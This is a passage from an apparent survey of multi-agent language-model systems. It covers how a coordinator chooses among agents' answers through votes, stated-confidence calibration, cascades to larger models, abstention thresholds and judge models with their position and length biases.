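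Hossain and colleagues used correlations between judges to decide which majority verdicts to keep, without changing any of them. In constructed cases where one group of biased judges failed together, counting only support from outside that group made the kept verdicts 2.3 to 4.9 points more accurate. On eight sets of real factual questions, neither this method nor a general discount for correlated judges beat a plain majority. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores an answer by how much it helps a model predict another model's response, but a shared mistake can also improve that prediction.

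Changing what the agents see may help more than changing how the coordinator counts their votes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three set-ups to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings. The set-ups presented the material differently and made different mistakes. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single set-up. On the debt question, an agent that reads only the footnotes might likewise help more than another copy of an agent that overlooked them.

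## Can a coordinator trust an agent's stated confidence?

A coordinator can ask each agent how likely its answer is to be right, then report the answer with the highest stated probability. This takes only a few extra tokens per agent and works with any commercial model. It could also select a right answer that would lose a majority vote. In the debt question, if the agent that noticed the footnote gives 0.95 and the two that overlooked it give 0.60, the coordinator reports the right answer, "yes". But it reports the wrong answer, "no", if the two that overlooked the footnote give 0.95 and the other agent gives 0.80.

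### Ranking and calibration

Stated confidence can be useful in two ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures, and it can be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An agent can have either property without the other. If its confidence is 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong, it ranks its answers perfectly but is badly overconfident in the wrong ones. If it is right on 68% of questions and its confidence is always 68%, it is perfectly calibrated, but a coordinator can't use that confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

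The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
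| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105.

ECE depends on where researchers put the edges of the bins, and it doesn't measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. If every answer in a bin has the bin's average confidence, this agent scores 0.216. If the agent instead reported 0.68 for every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.218. Correcting its three confidence levels to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 would also bring the ECE to zero, and would improve the Brier score to 0.202.

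### The overconfident weak agent

Suppose a strong agent is right 80% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 0.80, while a weak agent is right 50% of the time and always outputs 0.95. A coordinator that takes the most confident answer always chooses the weak agent's answer and scores 50%, while picking an agent at random would score 65%. A log-odds vote based on stated confidence instead of measured accuracy has the same problem, because it gives the weak agent's vote a weight of 2.94 and the strong agent's a weight of 1.39.

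Applying the same correction to both agents' confidence can't rank the strong agent's 0.80 above the weak agent's 0.95 if the correction preserves order. At best, it gives both agents the same value, 0.65, and the coordinator has to choose at random. Correcting each agent separately can lower the weak agent's 0.95 to 0.50 and leave the strong agent's 0.80 unchanged. The coordinator then follows the strong agent and scores 80%.

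That is no better than using the strong agent as a fixed model, which takes half as many calls. To do better, the coordinator needs stated confidence that varies with which agent is more likely to be right. Suppose the weak agent says 0.99 on a fifth of the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.94 on the rest, where it is right 40% of the time. If the coordinator corrects each agent's confidence separately, it follows the weak agent on that fifth and the strong agent elsewhere. If the strong agent is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, the system scores 82%. But the weak agent may be most confident on easy questions. If the strong agent is right on 95% of that fifth, and still on 80% overall, following the weak agent there lowers the score to 79%.

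Weak models tend to be overconfident. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports that, among six models answering questions about 37 programming languages, the weaker ones, such as Mistral and Phi-3, consistently overestimated their performance. GPT-4o's confidence was much closer to its performance.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some had unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

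| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the least accurate model and the worst calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was more than twice as large. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing and stating 25% confidence each time.

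More recent models also differ in how they use the confidence scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six flagship models three times each on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98.5% confidence on average and was right 82.9% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated about 92% and was right 89.4% of the time. A coordinator that chose the more confident answer would mostly have chosen GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though that model was less accurate.

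With so few questions, the difference in accuracy could be luck, and Sánchez doesn't rank the models. The marking program also rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million", so some of the apparent overconfidence may be marking error.

### A separate correction for each model

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) found that, in a pool of 18 models, those with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate on BigCodeBench, a programming test. When one model was right and another wrong on the same task, choosing the more confident model picked the correct one less than half the time.

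MARGIN corrects each model's stated confidence as results come in. It divides the confidence scale into three bands and tracks each model's recent accuracy and average stated confidence in each band. It then multiplies each new confidence score by the ratio of accuracy to average confidence in its band. If a model has been right 60% of the time with an average stated confidence of 0.90, the ratio is 0.67, and its next score of 0.90 becomes 0.60. When a band has few results, MARGIN relies more on the model's record across all bands. The band's own record counts for half once it holds 100 answers.

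Each new result gets a weight of 4%, so the correction mostly reflects the last 25 or so answers in the band and can adapt when the kind of work changes. Armstrong proves that giving mistakes more weight than successes biases the estimate. If mistakes get twice the weight, an agent that is right 60% of the time ends up with an estimated accuracy of about 43%.

Armstrong used the corrected confidence figures to weight votes on three programming tests. On two of them, this raised accuracy by 4.3 and 14.0 percentage points compared with using raw confidence. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their code matched exactly, so the vote was probably close to picking the most confident answer.

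The method requires knowing whether each model's answer was right, including the answers that weren't chosen. A coding system can run tests on every program. The debt question has no similar test, so an expert would have to check all three agents' answers.

Coordinators can also measure an agent's confidence without relying on what it states. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2025) used calibrated log-likelihood, which is based on the probability a model assigns to the words of an answer. Choosing the most confident answer by this measure beat a majority vote, with improvements of about 4% on GSM8K, 3% on MMLU and 5% on ARC. However, these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

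### The Argonne audit

In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, examined what happens when confidence decides which agent speaks. They analysed records of three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b working on 4,181 olympiad-style maths problems. At each turn, every copy privately gave an answer and a confidence score. The most confident copy then wrote a public message that all three could read before the next turn.

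The copies' stated confidence averaged 79%, but only 52% of their answers were right. Their Brier score was 0.302, worse than the 0.250 that a constant confidence of 52% would have produced. Calibration was worst on hard problems, with an ECE of 0.10 on the easiest of ten difficulty levels and between 0.31 and 0.41 on the five hardest.

Confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found almost the same AUROC, 0.714, on much harder questions. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to predict its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis, then had it attempt 87 of them.

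The Argonne team corrected the calibration with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, adjusted so that it never falls as confidence rises. They fitted the correction on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. This cut the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 and lowered the Brier score to 0.208. With bins that held equal numbers of answers, the corrected ECE was between 0.028 and 0.047, still far below the original. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that the same technique cut the ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge.

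The correction left the AUROC at 0.72, because it changed the numbers but barely changed their order. Even that ranking did little to help the coordinator choose:

| Rule for choosing an answer | Right |
|---|---|
| Random | 49.0% |
| Majority vote | 49.6% |
| Most confident | 49.7% |
| Trained predictor of correctness | 49.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 50.1% |
| Oracle | 54.9% |

When three copies of one model were polled at temperature 0, only 1,184 of 11,122 polls contained both a right answer and a wrong one. In those polls, the right answer had higher confidence than the wrong one in just 57% of comparisons, with ties counting half. Most of the AUROC of 0.72 must therefore have come from comparing answers across different problems and turns.

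The trained predictor had the same weakness. It used everything the coordinator knew at the time, and its AUROC was 0.81, well above that of confidence alone. Its most useful input was the round number. Answers from later rounds were more often wrong, probably because the agents had already finished the easy problems. But all the answers in a poll come from the same round, so the round number improves the prediction without helping the coordinator choose among them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the answers in the pool limited the result more than the rule for choosing did. The oracle would still gain about five points, but to achieve any of that gain, a predictor would need information that differs among the answers in a poll.

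### When higher confidence means worse answers

The Argonne team repeated the audit with a biology test and with Google's Gemma 4 31B.

| Agents and subject | Stated confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Most confident | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, maths | 79.0% | 51.8% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 72.9% | 59.3% | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 87.9% | 49.1% | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
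| Gemma 4 31B, maths | 83.9% | 49.1% | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

With Gemma, following the most confident agent was 5.6 points worse than random choice on biology and 11.2 points worse on maths. Random choice had a small advantage because it picked only among readable answers, but this probably explains little of the gap, since 98.4% of Gemma's polls were readable. The team doesn't give confidence intervals for these comparisons.

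Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.023 or less in all four settings. For Gemma on maths it reached 0.001, apparently by moving nearly every confidence score close to 0.49, the model's overall accuracy. Those scores are almost useless for choosing an answer, even though they are almost perfectly calibrated. A separate correction for each agent wouldn't have fixed this, since all the agents ran on the same model. Before using confidence to choose, an operator therefore needs to check whether the more confident of two answers to the same question is right more often.

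### The answer that wins the turn

Agents also changed their answers between the private poll and the public message. With gpt-oss-120b on maths, the two answers differed in 20.4% of cases. On one problem whose correct answer was 27, the three agents privately answered 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78. The tie rule gave the turn to the agent that had answered 27, but it then announced 24. In the next round, all three agents settled on 27.

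In 62.4% of the changes, the new answer matched nothing the agent could see from earlier in the discussion, so the agent had evidently worked through the problem again. The changes turned a right answer into a wrong one 25.7% of the time and a wrong answer into a right one 17.4% of the time. Over all cases, including those without a change, they lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. In the other three settings, changes raised accuracy by 0.9 to 12.2 points.

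Forcing agents to keep their first answer could therefore do harm, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test it. But if an agent's message gives a different answer from the one it gave in the poll, the coordinator shouldn't apply the confidence from the poll to the new answer. It can ask the agent for a new confidence figure after the message.

### Sending doubtful questions to a larger model

A cascade can send a larger model the questions that its small model answers with the least confidence, but this improves an answer only when the small model is wrong and the larger one is right.

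In October 2026, *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* tested this with small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and larger ones of 3 to 4 billion from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The paper measured confidence as the gap between the small model's probabilities for its top two options, not as a figure the model stated. The table shows how well low confidence identified mistakes that the large model would correct, and how much accuracy rose when the cascade sent the large model the half of the questions on which the small model was least confident, instead of a random half.

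| Task | AUROC | Gain over random escalation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

On knowledge and reasoning, confidence was close to useless. Even in the most confident fifth of their answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the model family. The larger models corrected 15% to 18% of all answers, but both models failed on about two thirds of the questions, and low confidence didn't distinguish those from the ones the larger model could answer. The small models scored only 15% to 21% on this task, so they had little knowledge for their confidence to reflect. A stronger small model's confidence might be more useful.

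Using one confidence threshold for every language also meant that questions in some languages were escalated to larger models more often than others. When half of all questions were escalated, the gap between the most and least escalated languages reached 30 percentage points in one case. English had the lowest average escalation rate, at 44%. Giving each language the same escalation quota removed the gap and changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

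### Predicting failure but not the remedy

An agent that doubts its answer could try again, or the coordinator could bring in other agents. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026), another Argonne study, tested whether a model's confidence shows which kind of extra work will help. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b on the same 4,181 maths problems in four ways: one direct attempt, repeated self-correction, a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and a group discussion. After the direct attempt, they asked the model how likely its answer was to be right.

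The table gives both AUROC and AUPRC. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged problems that belong to the target group, averaged over all thresholds. Random guessing gives a value equal to the group's share of all problems.

| What low confidence has to predict | Share of problems | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct attempt fails | 43.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| It fails, but another method succeeds | 36.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
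| The first two methods fail, but the planner's team succeeds | 8.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Only the group discussion succeeds | 4.2% | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The model was good at predicting its own failures, but its confidence didn't reliably show when the planner's team or the discussion was worth the extra tokens. Much of the drop in AUPRC comes from these cases being rare, since all four values are about two to two and a half times what guessing would give. But false alarms waste many tokens, because a discussion used 622,000 on average on the test problems, compared with 18,000 for a direct attempt.

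A single confidence score is also unlikely to identify the right method. Low confidence shows that a problem is hard, but a hard problem might need self-correction, a discussion or something other than the four methods. All four failed on the same 7.3% of the problems.

Yang and colleagues then built a simple gate. The model stated its confidence before any attempt, and the gate accepted a single attempt if that figure was at least 70 and used self-correction otherwise. On 423 test problems, the gate solved 78.0% and used 45,000 tokens per problem. A version of gpt-oss-120b that chose among all the methods solved 73.8% with 71,000 tokens per problem. The oracle, which used whichever working method took the fewest tokens, solved 92.4%.

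The gate looks less useful when compared with always using self-correction, which solved 78.5% of the same problems with 47,600 tokens. The gate used about 5% fewer tokens but solved slightly fewer problems.

### Confidence in the system's answer

A user who receives one answer from several agents needs one confidence figure for that answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* that the share of agents that voted for the answer can be too low or too high to serve as that figure. If two of five agents that haven't communicated agree and the other three each give a different answer, the winner's vote share is only 40%. The winner may be right much more often than that, because independent agents seldom choose the same wrong answer. After agents have communicated, they may agree because one persuaded the others, and the vote share is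 then too high.

Across five tests, vote share had an average ECE of 0.18. As with a single agent, calibration was easier to improve than ranking. A standard correction fitted on past results reduced the average ECE to 0.08 but left the AUROC at 0.73.

Combining the agents' own confidence figures creates a different problem. If two agents independently give the same answer to a question with two options, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.80, the chance that they are right is

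0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

A combined confidence of 0.94 is too high if the models often make the same mistakes. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a system that estimates, without an answer key, how far to trust each model. The system's average confidence in its final answers was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, June 2026) proposes ways to produce a better confidence figure. The experiments used five tests and 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 32B. Both agents in a pair answered, read each other's reasoning and answered again. In the main method, gated fusion, an agent's second answer replaces its first only if its confidence rose by more than a learned threshold. If the two remaining answers agree,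 the system combines their confidence with the formula above. If they disagree, it takes the more confident answer and lowers its confidence to reflect the other agent's.

To allow for shared mistakes, the system multiplies the combined log-odds by a discount learned from past results. The median discount was 0.65, so two agreeing agents counted for about two thirds as much as independent ones would. With that discount, the 0.94 in the example becomes 0.86. If the agents disagree at 0.80 and 0.60, the figure for the stronger answer falls from 0.73 to 0.65. The discount hardly changed the ranking, but it reduced the ECE of gated fusion. The ECE fell from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence was based on the probability of the answer's words, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence.

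Elahi and colleagues measured how well confidence ranked the answers by discarding the least confident ones step by step and averaging the accuracy of the rest. By this measure, gated fusion beat the better single agent by 1.4 to 11.0 points, depending on the test and the type of confidence. It also did significantly better than ordinary debate and debate held only when the agents disagreed.

A second method, weighted stream voting, gives a learned weight to each of the four answers, two from before the exchange and two from after it. It did best on MMLU, with gains of 12.5 and 15.2 points, but fell slightly below the single agent on some other tests. Neither method made the answers much more accurate. Gated fusion changed the accuracy score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, so its main benefit was a better indication of which answers to trust.

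### When to give no answer

A good confidence figure lets a coordinator abstain, for example by passing a question to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a human check costs $20. Reporting an answer with probability *p* of being right costs (1 − *p*) × $100 on average, which is less than $20 only when *p* is above 0.80. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this kind of threshold rule to work by Chow in 1970.

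The threshold rule depends on how well the confidence figures are calibrated. In the Argonne records for gpt-oss-120b on maths, a threshold of 0.70 applied to the raw figures kept 75% of the answers, but only 59% of those were right. After the isotonic correction, the same threshold kept 14% of the answers, and 91% of those were right. The operator gets much more reliable answers but has to handle the other 86% another way.

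An operator with no past results to fit a correction can at least ask the agent for two confidence estimates and use the lower one. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a test of this on coding tasks, with one estimate from before the work and one from after. Compared with using only the later estimate, taking the lower one reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, which are still large errors.

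Agents seldom decline to answer unless asked to. When Sánchez buried the relevant documents among others, none of the six models declined. Among the wrong answers that came with a confidence figure, 72% had one of 80 or more. With more lenient marking, that share fell to about half.

An agent may be confident in its answer even when the question can't be answered from the information it has. For example, if the pages a user pasted in leave out last year's revenue, no agent can tell from them whether debt grew faster than revenue. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) therefore estimates separately whether a question can be answered and whether the answer is right, and requires both estimates to be high. Its tests used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. With a threshold on answer confidence alone, set high enough to reject most unanswerable questions, no model gave more than 41% of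 the correct answers it could have given. The tests were very small, with only 8 to 17 correct answers available per model.

A low confidence figure also doesn't show what is wrong. *EARS* (2026) proposes that an agent that stops work should report why it stopped and what the coordinator could do next. For the debt question, the report "last year's revenue is missing" would let the coordinator look for the missing page or ask the user for it. A confidence of 0.30 might instead lead it to call a more expensive model, which wouldn't have the page either.

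## Can a judge model pick out the right answer?

A judge model gives the coordinator an assessment of the answers in addition to the confidence each agent states in its own. The judge can select a correct answer that lost the vote, such as the lone "yes" on the debt question, but it can also reject a correct answer that won.

### Four ways to judge

A judge can score each answer separately. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system that answers biomedical questions. Its judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the source documents, then picks one answer or combines several. Scores are easy to compare, but several answers may get the same score.

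Comparing answers in pairs makes ties less likely, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Three answers make 3 pairs and eight make 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Ranking the whole set takes one call, but the judge has to compare all the answers at once.

The best models are now good at telling a right answer from a wrong one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labelled for correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and GPT-4o 66.7%. A judge that does well on one kind of material may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between chat answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench.

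The fourth method is an external check, such as running a program against tests. Unlike the other three methods, a test depends on what the program does when it runs. A judge's verdict is another prediction by a language model, so it can be wrong for the same reason as the answer, and a persuasive explanation can sway it.

Josef Chen gave 18 models 63 hard programming problems and graded their programs with tests. The best model solved 82.5% of the problems, and 92.1% were solved by at least one model. A coordinator that could run those tests on every program would score 92.1%. A coordinator usually has fewer tests than the graders, though, and a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they don't cover. If a language model writes the tests, they may contain its misunderstanding of the task. Many questions also allow only a partial check. A calculator can confirm the growth rates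 in the debt question, but not that the agent used the restated figure.

### How well a judge ranks eight answers

The systems that Ji and colleagues tested on medical questions scored 13 to 14 percentage points below the oracle. In two of them, a judge chose the final answer. In the open committee, the agents read one another's answers before the judge chose. In the evidence board, a program pooled the agents' arguments, and the judge didn't see who had made them or how many agents had chosen each answer.

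| System | Right | Tokens, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 |

The board's small lead over the vote could be due to chance. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the board reported the most common answer 59.61% of the time, and the committee did so 73.25% of the time. Hiding the counts seems to have helped the board choose right answers that were outnumbered, but it must have missed as many right answers in other cases, since it was no more accurate overall.

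These systems differ in several ways at once, so Ji and colleagues also tested the judge alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) attempted 15,336 reasoning questions from four tests, up to 128 times each. The same model then acted as judge, ranking the attempts from best to worst in sets of eight. It received each attempt's reasoning but not the answer letter chosen. The researchers scored the rankings with rank AUC, which compares only answers from the same set.

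The judge did better on questions that the model answered correctly more often. On questions the model hardly ever got right, rank AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The fitted curve reached half of its rise above 0.5 where 14.7% of attempts were right. On HLE, a much harder exam, the halfway point was 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones.

The pattern remained in a repeat test where every set had exactly two right and six wrong answers, and the halfway point was 12.2%. The judge's difficulty therefore came from the questions themselves, not from having fewer right answers to find. On a question the model rarely gets right, its right and wrong reasoning are hard to tell apart.

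### Combining the ranking with the vote

A ranking can be useful even if the answer at the top is wrong. Ji and colleagues combined it with the vote by giving each of the eight answers a weight of

(8 − *i*)^*t*

where *i* is the number of answers ranked above it and *t* sets how much the ranking counts. The coordinator adds up the weights behind each answer and reports the one with the highest total. Suppose eight agents answer the debt question, five say "no" and three say "yes", and the judge ranks them as follows. The weights are for *t* = 2.

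| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weight | 64 | 49 | 36 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Voting gives "no", and so does taking the judge's first choice. The combined rule gives "yes", by 110 to 94, because the judge ranked all three "yes" answers near the top.

At *t* = 0 every answer has the same weight, so the rule is a plain vote. At *t* = 5 the top answer's weight of 32,768 exceeds the other seven combined (29,008), so the judge's first choice always wins. When *t* is below 5, a single right answer can't beat seven identical wrong ones, even if the judge ranks it first. Two right answers ranked first and second can beat six identical wrong ones if *t* is at least 2.

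Ji and colleagues applied these rules to 81,390 stored sets of eight answers, five sets for each of 16,278 questions from five tests:

| Rule | Right |
|---|---|
| One answer at random | 42.53% |
| Vote (*t* = 0) | 63.82% |
| Combined (*t* = 2 to 4) | 70.82% to 70.95% |
| Judge's first choice (*t* = 5) | 69.04% |

Every rule chose from the same answers, so the judge's seven-point gain over the vote comes entirely from its choices. Shuffling the judge's rankings lowered accuracy to 42.47%, no better than picking an answer at random.

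The gain could be smaller in ordinary use. To get varied answers, the researchers told the model to consider a different option each time, though it could reject that option. This probably produced more wrong answers and more disagreement than asking the same question repeatedly, so the judge had more errors to correct.

### The middle range

The next table shows how much more accurate the judge's first choice was than a vote, depending on how often the model's attempts at the question were right. It leaves out 363 questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong.

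| Attempts that were right | Questions | Gain over a vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12.5% | 2,407 | +6.02 |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 10,269 | +7.87 |
| Over 62.5% | 3,239 | −3.22 |

A judge is most needed when right answers are scarce, because a vote will usually miss them, but the judge ranks answers worst when right ones are scarcest. It still gains six points in the first row, though much of that may come from ignoring the vote rather than from good judgement. A vote seldom picks a right answer that turns up less than one time in eight, while a random pick would find it up to 12.5% of the time. The middle row accounts for about 95% of the judge's net gain. In the last row, the vote is already reliable and the judge mostly adds mistakes.

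A right answer can also be rare in one set by bad luck, even when the model usually gets the question right. Judges handle this case much better. In sets of six with exactly one right answer, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 40.1 percentage points. When at least a quarter of the six were right, the vote beat the judge by 4.0 points.

A coordinator can't tell from a 6–2 split alone whether the two agents made a mistake or noticed a footnote that the other six overlooked. This is a good reason to use the combined rule, which keeps one bad ranking from overturning a strong majority.

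The judge's advantage over a vote also shrinks as the number of answers grows. With two answers, a vote is no better than picking one at random, and the judge's first choice was 13.52 points more accurate. With 14 answers, the judge's lead was 0.75 points, small enough to be due to chance, and with 16 the vote was slightly ahead. Ji and colleagues estimate that each 1,000 extra right answers cost $0.10 in judging with two answers per set and $6.28 with 14. They based the estimate on the length of the stored text, so it probably leaves out the tokens the models used for hidden reasoning.

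### Reading the answers or solving the question?

A judge could pick the right answer by finding a flaw in the reasoning behind the other answers, or by solving the question itself and looking for a match. Ji and colleagues varied what the judge saw in 713 sets where wrong answers outnumbered right ones. Rank AUC was 0.684 when the judge saw both the answers and the reasoning and 0.654 when it saw only the answers, so reading the reasoning added just 0.03. Attaching each answer to another agent's reasoning lowered the AUC to 0.482.

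This suggests that the judge relied largely on its own view of the question, which would explain why it failed on questions DeepSeek rarely got right. DeepSeek was judging its own answers, so the same gaps in knowledge presumably affected both the answers and the judgments. The pattern remained when a different model, Mimo v2.5, was the judge.

DeepSeek was far more useful as a judge of Mimo's answers when Mimo's optional reasoning was off. A vote among 16 of those answers was right 20.28% of the time, while DeepSeek's first choice was right 57.73% of the time. With reasoning on, the judge raised accuracy only from 61.83% to 64.79%. Without reasoning, Mimo may have argued for whichever option it was prompted to consider, and such answers would be easy to reject.

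The 37-point gain alone is not a strong case for judging, because a vote among DeepSeek's own answers scored 63.82% on a larger set of similar questions. An operator that can afford a strong judge should check how well that model answers the questions itself.

The same doubt applies to *AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to list competing hypotheses, weigh the evidence against each and then decide. Mistral 7B alone scores 59.4% on MMLU. When it supplied the answers, voting methods reached 60% to 61% and the trained judge reached 74.3%, while a decision-maker without this procedure scored 50.9%. But a reasoning version of Qwen-7B that followed the same procedure without the training scored 72.7%, so most of the improvement may come from a more capable model reconsidering the question.

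### Biases

Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured the bias as the gap between 50% and how often the judge chose the first answer. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

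Repeating the same comparison won't expose a judge's bias towards the first or second answer. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts each time, yet they were the two most biased judges. A judge can also have a low average bias because it favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others.

Position bias also depends on the material being judged. GPT-4o-mini had a bias of only 4.7 points on MT-Bench, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts when the order changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), changing the order of two summaries affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second.

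The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of judgments, and the coordinator needs another way to settle ties, such as a vote. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Swapping can't supply knowledge the judge lacks, so a judge that always picked the second answer would produce only ties.

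Newer judges seem to need the remedy less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the order of the answers hardly changed their verdicts.

The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about 37 times less than the 2026 judges. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Good calibration didn't prevent these biases, so an operator considering these models for their price would have to test for them on its own material.

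Lukassen and colleagues count changed verdicts as bias only to the extent that they exceed the judge's usual inconsistency. If 12% of verdicts change when an answer is padded with extra words, and 4% change when the judge sees the original prompt again, the bias is 8 percentage points. They also pad each answer in turn. A judge that likes long answers makes new mistakes only when the worse answer is padded, and a judge that dislikes them makes new mistakes only when the better answer is padded.

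Norman and colleagues measured length bias differently, by correlating the difference in length between answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which they take as a sign that the bias has largely disappeared. This is weaker evidence than a padding test would give, because longer answers may also be better or worse for other reasons. The textbook suggests either telling the judge to penalise needless length or cutting every answer to the same length, but cutting could remove the conclusion or the sentence about the footnote.

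Recent evidence that judges prefer text from their own model family is thin. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found judges favouring their own outputs, but they didn't test for this themselves. In *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026), three judges compared a single Claude Opus answer with the answer chosen from a team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team's win rate was 95.8% with Claude Sonnet as judge, 75.6% with GPT-5-mini and 59.5% with DeepSeek. These differences don't clearly show family preference, because the single answer also came from Claude, and a simple preference for Claude's text should have lowered Sonnet's figure.

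Choosing a judge from another model family is still an easy precaution, and it may also reduce shared mistakes. Adding more judges helps less than might be expected, because judges, like voting models, often fail on the same questions.

### Writing a new answer from the drafts

A coordinator can also ask a model to write a new answer from the agents' drafts. The oracle's score doesn't limit this method, because the new answer can combine correct parts of different drafts. On the debt question, for example, the model could take the restated debt figure from one draft and the correct revenue from another, even if neither draft had both.

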